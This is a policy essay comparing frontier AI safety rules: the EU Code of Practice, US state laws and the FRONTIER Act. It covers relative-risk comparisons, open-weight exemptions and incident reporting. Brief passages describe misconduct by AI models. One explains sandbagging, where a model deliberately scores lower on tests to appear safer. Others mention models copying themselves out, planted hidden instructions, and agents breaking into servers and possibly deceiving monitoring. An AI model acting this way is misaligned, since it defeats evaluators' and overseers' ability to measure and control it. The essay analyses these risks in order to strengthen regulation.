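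Others think developers have too much freedom. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing the law using definitions that developers partly set themselves and that are hard to compare. Each developer decides what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, but doesn't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without requiring developers to make particular ones.

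This criticism is right about vague requirements but much weaker on specific ones. "Prevent unauthorised access to stored weights" is specific enough for two competent engineers to agree on whether most substitutes meet it. "Acceptable" systemic risk is far less specific, and signing the Code only partly solves this, because signatories also set their own criteria for what is acceptable. But they must give the AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold. The AI Office could reasonably ask Meta for the same.

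Vagueness seems the more serious problem, because a developer that can't tell what "adequate" means has a strong reason to copy the Code to be safe. A gap analysis could help with both problems if it compared a company's measures with the Code's objectives instead of with the measures the Code lists. Meta would then have to explain how it stops a thief from reading stolen weights, but not why it doesn't keep its keys on a particular chip.

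The AI Office could also publish short decisions on substitutes, as the FAA does for aircraft. Each could state the objective, the general type of substitute and the tests it passed, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. A start-up could then use an accepted alternative without paying to build the whole case itself, and officials would find it harder to refuse Meta something they had already allowed OpenAI.

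## Can a model be accepted because it is no riskier than another?

Under the EU Code, if a developer shows that a new model is about as safe as one that has already passed, several duties no longer apply, including the duty to bring in outside evaluators. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on the other two, it can spend most of its effort on Opus.

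Accepting a model because it is no riskier than another saves work with little loss of safety, if the new model is weaker and the old one was safe. Most of the difficulty is in proving those two things.

### Choosing a reference and comparing with it

Appendix 2 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, applies to one risk at a time, so a model can pass the comparison for cyberattacks and fail it for biological weapons. The developer first needs a safe reference model, which has to meet three conditions:

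- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The developer has enough visibility into its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

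- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on short, up-to-date model benchmarks, both for general ability and for abilities specific to the risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards, and nothing else the developer knows, suggests a materially higher risk.

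The benchmarks would miss some dangerous changes that the other conditions should catch. For example, a developer might connect a slightly weaker model to machines that can run laboratory experiments. The model would score lower but could now cause harm in a new way. A developer might also publish the new model's weights when the reference model runs only on the developer's servers. The Code lists holding back the weights at first as an example of a safeguard, so the developer would have to count this difference.

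The developer must also leave a "sufficiently wide" safety margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model. The Code gives no figure for this margin.

The first condition is lenient for models that predate the Code, which need no assessment. This probably does little harm at the frontier, where a new model will nearly always outscore any model from early 2025.

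A reference model can lose its status, for instance after an incident that shows its safeguards don't work. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped. Appendix 2 doesn't require the developer to take the newer model off the market in the meantime, although the developer must still act if it finds the risk unacceptable. Six months seems too long when the reference lost its status because of an incident, since the newer model may have the same fault.

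### What the developer no longer has to do

If the comparison succeeds, the developer doesn't need to:

- have independent outside evaluators test the model for that risk before release;
- give outside evaluators free access after release to study that risk, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards;
- publish a summary of the Model Report, or of its safety framework if all its models qualify;
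- update the Model Report every six months, if the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified.

It must still test the model itself, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison condition by condition. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk therefore exaggerated slightly in saying that very few specific duties remain for the smaller models.

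Nearly all of the lost duties help outsiders check the developer's work. If a developer makes a bad comparison, the AI Office may be the only one able to notice. A better rule would still require the developer to publish the name of the reference model, the tests it used and both sets of scores, which would fit on a page.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a developer has fully assessed a reference model for biological risk and wants to compare three newer models with it. The developer uses a general test of 1,000 questions and a test of 400 questions on dangerous biology.

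| Model | General score | Biology score | Biology difference from the reference | Upper limit of the true difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 78% | 52% | | |
| Small model | 70% | 45% | −7 points | −1.2 points |
| Science model | 74% | 57% | +5 points | +10.8 points |
| Updated model | 77% | 51% | −1 point | +4.8 points |

The last column allows for chance. On 400 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points. Adding 1.645 times this standard error, about 5.8 points, to the observed difference gives an upper limit at 95% confidence.

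The small model passes because, even at the upper limit, it is worse than the reference at dangerous biology, and the same calculation puts it at least 4.8 points behind on the general test. The science model fails because it is better than the reference at dangerous biology, the capability that matters for this risk, even though it is less capable overall. The developer could argue that five points is a minor increase, but it would need evidence of what those five points allow a user to do.

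The updated model is a harder case because it could actually be almost five points better at biology than the reference, even though it scored lower on both tests. It would pass on a quick reading of the Code, but a serious safety margin would rule it out. To reduce the allowance for chance from 5.8 points to one, the developer would need a test of about 13,500 questions, and few people can write good questions on dangerous biology. The developer could get a more precise answer from the existing test by comparing the two models question by question, because many of the same questions are probably hard for both. If the result were still unclear, the developer should pay for the outside evaluation.

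### Who has a model to compare with

The Code assumes that a developer has enough visibility into all of its own models. It assumes the same for anyone else's model only if the developer has all the information, including the weights, that it would need to carry out the full assessment itself.

Anthropic can therefore compare a new Haiku with Opus. A start-up releasing its first model can't easily do the same, even if its model is identical to Haiku. It can send questions to Opus and read what Anthropic publishes, but it doesn't have the weights or a full account of the safeguards. The wording allows the start-up to prove visibility in some other way, but a rival is unlikely to help it do so.

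Open-weight models solve only part of this problem. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, early enough to need no assessment, and anyone can download it. The start-up would still have to learn enough about how DeepSeek trained the model and what safeguards it has. DeepSeek's newer models would probably fail the first condition, because DeepSeek hasn't signed the Code and so has no Model Report under it. A recent model from Mistral, which has signed the Code, would be a better candidate.

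There is good reason to treat companies differently here, because a developer knows about its own model's near misses and failed safeguards, while a competitor sees only what has become public. But a company with a large family of models can then release new ones more cheaply, and a newcomer pays for outside evaluation each time. The AI Office could reduce this advantage because it receives the Model Reports of all signatories. It could run the same tests on the newcomer's model and on an established reference model, then tell the newcomer only whether its model passed.

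### When a stronger model is free to download

Another relative rule in the Code concerns theft. Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models, but it exempts any model less capable than at least one model with downloadable weights. Stealing an exempt model would gain a thief little, because a more capable one can already be downloaded.

The open model doesn't have to be safe, and nobody needs to have assessed it. One release by any company in the world can therefore end a security duty for many other companies.

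How many models this exemption covers depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap with an index designed to compare models over time. The gap for each open model is the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November.

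By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro is better than every closed model that was publicly available before September 2026, so all of those models fall outside Commitment 6. They include Claude Fable 5, the best public model when it came out in June. The Code required Anthropic to protect the model's weights for at most about five months after release. Anthropic may well continue to do so, since its own policy includes security controls, but a company that wanted to save money could stop.

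Other measurements give longer gaps:

- The UK's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
- Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*.
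- *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

The difference between public and private tests is worrying because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. If a gap of eight to ten months is closer to the truth, Claude Fable 5 would need protection until sometime between February and April 2027. Commitment 6 doesn't specify which test to use.

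It also doesn't specify whether the open model has to be better at everything. A closed model could be worse than Kimi at most tasks but better at designing a pathogen, so its theft would matter a great deal. Given the Code's purpose, the exemption should apply only to a model that is worse than the open model in every ability relevant to a systemic risk.

Even then, a free model isn't always a substitute for a stolen one. Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's configuration for it lists at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top. A criminal group without a data centre might much prefer a stolen compact model, even one inferior to Kimi.

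A bigger problem is that the exemption applies to all of Commitment 6, which includes checking training data for tampering and preventing a model from copying itself outside the developer's systems, as well as preventing theft. Someone who plants a hidden instruction in a model with millions of users can do harm however good the free alternatives are. The exemption should cover only the measures against theft.

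### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Developers have written similar conditions into their own frameworks. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the same framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the clause probably still applies.

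These are sensible conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because if a competitor already gives anyone the same dangerous help, OpenAI could greatly relax a safeguard and add little to the total risk.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do regardless of other developers' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises, for example, to keep its protections against help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. For more capable models, it recommends much stricter safety arguments but says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

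In two situations, Anthropic promises to delay models that could largely automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

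Neither promise applies in a close race between Anthropic, one careful competitor and one careless one, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. This may be the most likely kind of race, and the one in which a promise to wait would be most valuable. Under the policy, Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

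The policy can also raise standards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. If Anthropic relies on the argument that its model adds little to existing risk, it must describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

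Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was broader and vaguer. It said the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

The companies' main reason is that stopping alone may hand the lead to a less careful developer. Anthropic adds that careful developers would then lose the ability to do safety research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has applied the argument to countries. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

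Companies do sometimes slow down anyway. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its safeguards, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. If the release slipped by the same amount, the delay would use up nearly half of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured. A loss that large makes the company's reasoning easier to believe.

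But the argument has no obvious stopping point. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their commitments, though it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. I agree with GovAI about voluntary policies, but a legislature that binds every developer in its market has much less reason to copy these clauses into a minimum standard.

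### How a relative minimum drifts downwards

Suppose skilled testers try to get dangerous biological help from each new model, and the authority records how often they succeed. Three companies release models in turn, each slightly less safe than the last. The table compares three limits on the testers' success rate: half a percentage point above the latest accepted model's rate, half a percentage point above the first model's rate, and an absolute 3%.

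| Release | Testers' success rate | Compared with the latest accepted model | Compared with the first model | Absolute limit of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, first model | 2.0% | Starting point | Starting point | Passes |
| Company B, first model | 2.5% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Company C, first model | 3.0% | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Company A, second model | 3.5% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
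| Company B, second model | 4.0% | Passes | Fails | Fails |

With the moving comparison, the success rate doubles in four steps even though every company obeys the rule. After 20 more such releases it would be 14%. A rule that allowed any model no worse than one already available would be weaker still, because one careless company with a rate of 20% would make 20% acceptable for everyone.

Arguments about marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds, can fail even if no model becomes more dangerous. If five companies each have a model that gives the same dangerous help, withdrawing any one model would hardly reduce the danger, because an attacker could use the other four. Each company could then truthfully say that its model adds almost no risk, even though withdrawing all five would remove the danger.

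Appendix 2 of the EU Code offers some protection against this kind of drift. A new reference model must have completed the full assessment and been found acceptable. The six-month rule treats whatever a developer skipped as unfinished parts of that assessment, so a model accepted by comparison probably can't become the reference for the next one. This protection still depends on the developer's own definition of acceptable. Commitment 6 has no such protection, because its baseline moves with every open release.

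An absolute threshold doesn't change when a competitor behaves badly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported early evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI cited this evidence and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for more urgent work on monitoring and containment. The finding would have been just as serious if another company already had such a model.

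Absolute limits require somebody to choose a number without a long record of accidents to learn from, and a number that is too strict could hold back useful models for little benefit. I think a common minimum should set absolute limits for the few worst dangers and allow comparisons between models only for lesser dangers, where a mistake would do less harm.

### Tests that no longer separate the models

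All of these comparisons fail if the test is too easy. Suppose the reference model and the new model both answer 98% of the biology questions correctly, because the remaining questions are badly written. The new model could still be far more capable. The Code requires benchmarks to be at least state of the art, which should exclude a test like this, but a developer has little incentive to say that a test it favours has become too easy.

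Replacing the test creates a different problem, because scores on the old and new versions can't be compared. Raschka used a special index because the tests in the better-known one change between versions. SemiAnalysis instead gave the best model of each period a score of 100 and rated the others relative to it. That shows which models lead at a given time, but it wouldn't work as a safety limit, because a 95 in 2023 and a 95 in 2026 represent very different abilities. A developer that wants to use an older model as a reference should have to keep a working copy of it and run the current test on both models.

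Models that recognise a test threaten the comparison more seriously, because they might deliberately answer badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose the new model could answer 60% of the biology questions but gets a fifth of those wrong on purpose. It scores 48%, below the reference's 52%, and looks safer. The ranking might still hold if both models held back equally, but a more capable model is probably better at noticing a test. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and gives this as a reason why it can't guarantee its safety case for misaligned models.

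An absolute limit of 55% has the same problem, since a false score of 48% would pass it too. But under Appendix 2, the false score also removes the outside evaluation that might have exposed it. The Code requires developers to reduce the risk of such deception when they run these benchmarks, and it mentions extra training as one way to bring out a model's full abilities. The AI Office should ask for the results of that training before it accepts a comparison. If a few hours of training on similar questions raises the new model's score from 48% to 60%, outside evaluators should test it.

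## When does compliance with one law count under another?

Under the EU Code, a developer whose new model is no riskier than an accepted one doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report. A large developer that releases the same model in California must still publish a summary of its risk assessments, because California's law has no such exemption. Frontier developers sell the same models in many places, so they often face overlapping requirements like these. Lawmakers can reduce the overlap by accepting compliance with another law as equivalent, or a national legislature can replace several local laws with its own.

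### What the three state laws share

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), they amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will operate in those states as well as the rest of the country. California's law already applies. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois gives developers another year to publish frameworks and hire auditors.

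The texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly set out the shared duties in nearly the same words:

- A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
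- Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state.
- A large developer must also send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

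This definition specifies the size of the harm but sets no limit on its probability. Each developer chooses the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. One company could require stronger safeguards once its model lets 10% of novices complete a difficult laboratory task, while another waits until 50% can do it. Both would comply if they published their thresholds and followed them. The first company could move to 50% later, as long as it published the change and a justification. These laws therefore standardise the duty to have a framework much more than they standardise the level of safety.

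The duty to report incidents is more uniform, but narrower than it sounds. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovers its best model has been stolen may have nothing to report until someone gets hurt. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, that probably wouldn't have counted as loss of control, since there were no known injuries. It could still have counted as an incident if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

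### How the equivalence clauses work

All three laws let a developer meet some of its duties by following a federal standard. The text of California's incident-reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, sets out the procedure:

1. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's requirements for incident reporting must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, though the reports don't have to go to California. Its purpose must also be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
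2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the Office.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's incident-reporting section, to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates California's law.
5. If the federal standard stops meeting the conditions, the Office must revoke the designation.

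New York's procedure is almost the same, but Illinois's differs in several ways.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency, after consulting the attorney general |
| Wording | "May" designate | "May" designate | "Shall" designate |
| What the federal standard must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, the approach to reducing risk, and outside audits |
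| Duties it can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act |
| Copies of federal reports | Not required | Due to the state at the same time | Not required |
| If the developer breaks the federal standard | Violation of state law | Violation of state law | Violation of state law |

New York's requirement that developers send it copies of their federal incident reports is a good addition. Sending a copy takes almost no work, and the state learns of an incident as soon as federal officials do.

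Including guidance documents could allow California to enforce voluntary federal guidance. Suppose a federal agency published guidance on incident reporting that the federal government could not enforce. If California designated the guidance and a developer declared that it would use it, the developer would violate California law by not following it.

Illinois added the condition on audits because it is the only one of the three states to require them. The federal standard must require independent audits of large developers' catastrophic risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least as strict as Illinois's. Without this condition, a developer could avoid the annual audit by choosing a federal standard that didn't require one.

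Illinois needs the condition because a developer that follows the federal standard counts as complying with the entire act, including its protections for whistleblowers. But the conditions don't require the federal standard to protect whistleblowers. The words "to the extent" might stop a developer from getting credit for a duty that the federal standard lacks, but a court would have to decide. California and New York avoid the problem by giving credit only for the duty they have compared.

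Illinois also has a weaker way to end the credit. In California and New York, the developer loses it when the state revokes the designation. In Illinois, the agency must update its guidance if a federal standard no longer qualifies, but the act says only that the credit lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration. A developer could therefore argue that it may keep relying on a standard that federal officials have since weakened.

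### An invented federal rule

Suppose the US Department of Commerce required developers to report the same kinds of incident within 72 hours of confirming them and, as all three states do, to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in danger. The rule would not require audits.

Suppose a developer finds suspicious records on 1 March. By noon on 3 March it knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and its investigators confirm this at noon on 12 March. The federal deadline would be noon on 15 March, 72 hours after confirmation. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief, so the Illinois deadline would be noon on 6 March, nine days earlier. The two rules therefore aren't equivalent, even though they allow the same number of hours.

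New York's wording is less clear. It allows 72 hours from "a determination" that an incident has occurred or from when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that one has. A developer might argue that it can wait for the determination. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) treats reasonable belief as the standard. That reading makes more sense, because otherwise a slow investigation would postpone the deadline.

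California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident. If the developer discovered it on 3 March, the report would be due by 18 March, so the federal rule would be stricter in this case. But if the investigation had taken three weeks from 3 March, the federal deadline would have been 27 March. Even California should therefore insist on a latest possible reporting date before it accepts the federal rule.

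| Version of the federal rule | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours after confirmation | Doubtful | Probably fails | Fails |
| 72 hours after reasonable belief | Passes | Passes | Fails, because it has no audits |
| The same, with annual audits | Passes | Passes | Probably fails, because it covers only incidents |
| The same, with audits and a duty to publish and follow a framework | Passes | Passes | Probably passes |

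The third version probably does not qualify in Illinois, where a federal standard must also address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act. The act relies on frameworks and model reports as well as incident reports, so only a federal law about as broad as the FRONTIER Act is likely to qualify.

No state appears to have designated a federal standard. California's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, listed the reports due under SB 53 in May 2026 and mentioned no federal alternative. The New York and Illinois laws aren't in force yet. Congress also hasn't passed a frontier AI law that the states could designate, so Illinois's agency has nothing to designate despite the "shall" in its law.

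### Replacing the state laws

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

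The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing laws, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says it is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that her office said the bill would "federalize" the three state laws.

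Under the equivalence clauses, a developer can follow designated federal rules instead of the state's, but the state law remains in place. If federal officials weaken their rules, California can revoke the designation and its original duties apply again. States would lose that protection under section 9, so California could not restore a duty that federal officials had dropped. States would keep some power to enforce, because a state attorney general could opt in to receive reports and sue under the federal act.

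States would also lose the ability to try something first. Illinois required audits within a year of California passing a law without them, and the FRONTIER Act now contains an audit requirement too. If section 9 had been in force, Illinois could not have added its audit requirement. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, made a similar point about a proposal to override state laws for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI".

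In return, the bill would have federal officials set minimum requirements for frameworks, which none of the states does, and let them suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to a summary from Trahan's office, the bill counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if no one is injured. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a report 30 days late could cost up to $30 million, compared with $1 million under California's law.

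But nearly all of these gains come from the new federal duties, which Congress could create without overriding any state law. Pre-emption itself adds uniformity. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the panel Keith covered that companies need a consistent national standard and that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses. His association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

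That argument is much stronger for state AI laws in general than for these three. A company that reports every incident to all three states within 72 hours, publishes one detailed framework and hires an auditor who meets Illinois's terms would satisfy most of what they require. It would also need to file ownership statements and pay fees in New York and Illinois, but that inconvenience is not much of a reason to give up state oversight. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without section 9, the states could designate it and remove some of the remaining duplication.

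Trahan has since moved in that direction. On 19 November she released an outline of a version with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal act and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, according to a Politico report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The full text wasn't public either. Unless Congress passes the bill before its new members take office in January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

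A floor is the better design for a minimum standard, because it sets a common level without stopping anyone from going higher. But somebody has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal act requires incident reports within 72 hours and annual audits, while a state requires reports within 48 hours and no audits. If a court compares the laws as a whole, it has to decide whether getting reports a day earlier protects people more than an annual audit does. If it compares them duty by duty, the developer reports within 48 hours and also undergoes the federal audit. The second method is easier to apply and keeps the protections of both laws, so Congress should write it into the bill.

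### One framework for Europe and America

Only federal documents count under the state clauses, so following the EU Code does not automatically count as compliance in California, New York or Illinois. A developer can still save work if one document satisfies both the Code and state law.

METR's sample framework is useful for testing how much the EU Code and SB 53 overlap, because METR marked which passages come from each. When METR added SB 53 as a source in November 2025, the only substantial new subject on the contents list was reports on the risks of internal use. This suggests that a framework written for the EU Code already covers most of what SB 53 requires, though METR warns that its sample may not fully comply with either.

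| Duty | EU Code | State laws | Can one version serve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to cover | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and others the developer identifies | The three routes to catastrophic risk | Mostly, if it uses the wider European list |
| Thresholds | Risk tiers, including one above current abilities, and criteria for acceptable risk | Whatever thresholds the developer uses | Yes, if it meets the Code |
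| Publishing the framework | A summary, where necessary | The whole framework, with limited redactions | Yes, if the developer writes it for publication |
| New models | A detailed report to the AI Office | A public report with summaries | No, but the same tests can support both |
| Internal use | Part of the general risk assessment | Regular summaries to the state | No, the states need separate reports |
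| Incidents | Reports with deadlines that depend on severity | 72 hours or 15 days, and 24 hours in emergencies | One internal procedure, but separate reports |
| Outside checks | Evaluators who test models | In Illinois, auditors who check compliance | Not normally, because the tasks differ |

The Code and the state laws cover different risks, even where their headings are similar. The Code covers models that make it easier for people to carry out large cyberattacks. The state laws cover a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who directs the model at every step falls outside that part of the definition. The Code also covers harmful manipulation of large populations, which isn't on the state list. A framework limited to the state definition would therefore fall short in Europe, while one based on the Code's list would need only small additions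 to meet the state laws.

Thresholds are easier to combine, partly because both systems leave much of their definition to the developer. In METR's August 2025 version, one cyberattack threshold is the ability to solve, half the time, problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe such definitions. A developer could choose 80 hours instead and use the same text everywhere. The AI Office could ask why the remaining risk was acceptable, but the states have no comparable test for a weak threshold that the developer reports honestly.

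Using one document also creates a legal problem, because state laws that require companies to follow their published frameworks would also cover promises written for Europe. If a company promised outside testing to satisfy the Code and skipped it once, California's attorney general could seek a penalty, even though SB 53 doesn't require outside testing. New York and Illinois could also seek penalties, up to $3 million for repeat violations.

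This benefits the public because American authorities can enforce a promise made in Europe. But a company's lawyers may respond by publishing a short, cautious framework for US states and sending a fuller one to EU regulators. The laws could discourage this by requiring developers to publish any safety commitment made to another government, with the usual redactions for security. Outsiders could then see whether a company had promised more to Europeans than to Americans.

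### Recognition across borders

The CFTC accepts some French and German capital rules in place of its own, but no such arrangement seems to exist for frontier AI. A company that hasn't signed the EU Code could include the framework it wrote for California's law in the gap analysis it sends the AI Office. Officials would assess the framework as evidence of what the company does, but complying with California's law would not by itself establish compliance with EU law.

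SB 315, the law Illinois passed, recognises only federal standards. SB 3444, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would go further by giving credit to a developer that has written a similar safety protocol and "agrees to be bound" by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. An agreement with a federal agency could also qualify.

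Recognising European requirements is reasonable because they are more detailed than the American ones on most subjects. But agreeing to be bound is only a promise, like signing the EU Code. A better clause would, like the existing state laws, make a breach of the recognised standard a violation of state law. Illinois would then need to learn of breaches, so it should also require copies of any incident reports the developer sends to the AI Office.

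China is planning its own safety standards, but nobody can compare them duty by duty with the European and American ones until it publishes specific requirements for thresholds, testing and incident reports. Even then, the American equivalence clauses would exclude them. New York's law applies to frontier models that developers train, release or operate even partly in the state, so if Alibaba offered such a model there, it would have to report a critical safety incident to New York even if it had already reported it to the Chinese authorities.

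Incident reporting would be the easiest area in which countries could start recognizing compliance with each other's laws. Two governments could agree on one form, one deadline and one definition of an incident without agreeing on how dangerous a model may be. They would still have to trust each other with details of security failures, which the EU and the United States could probably do sooner than the United States and China.

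## Which developers must meet the minimum, and should smaller ones do less?

Nearly all frontier AI rules start with training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. For example, a Chinese company that offers a model in New York has to report incidents there only if it trained the model with enough compute. Under several of these rules, how much a developer has to do then depends on its revenue or spending.

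Training a typical language model takes about six operations per token (a fragment of text) for each parameter (one of the model's learned numbers). Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* gives the same figure, citing an Austrian regulator. This total is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ but below the American one of 10²⁶.

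### The entry tests

| Rule | Training compute | Size of the developer | Affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ | No test, though small firms get lighter terms under the EU Code | Count when deciding whether a firm is small |
| California, New York and Illinois | Above 10²⁶ | Fuller duties if revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year | Their revenue counts |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Their revenue and spending count |
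| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Their revenue and spending count |
| Anthropic's "Advanced AI Framework" | "Very large models" | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Unclear |

A model that reaches the European threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks, but can argue that the model exceptionally poses no such risk, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and mentions capability tests, the number of users and access to tools as possible grounds. The American texts are more rigid and don't cover a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however dangerous it is.

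The state laws also lag behind a company's growth. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, and California and New York do the same. A company whose sales jump from $100 million in 2027 to $5 billion in 2028 would therefore not count as large until January 2029. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's tier is recalculated every month.

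The federal bill's lowest tier covers any developer above 10²⁶ operations. These developers must report critical safety incidents and publish a report with each new model. Large developers must also publish a framework, register with the government and hire a compliance auditor every year. Very large ones must also hire a licensed verification organisation. Each tier carries the duties of those below it, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

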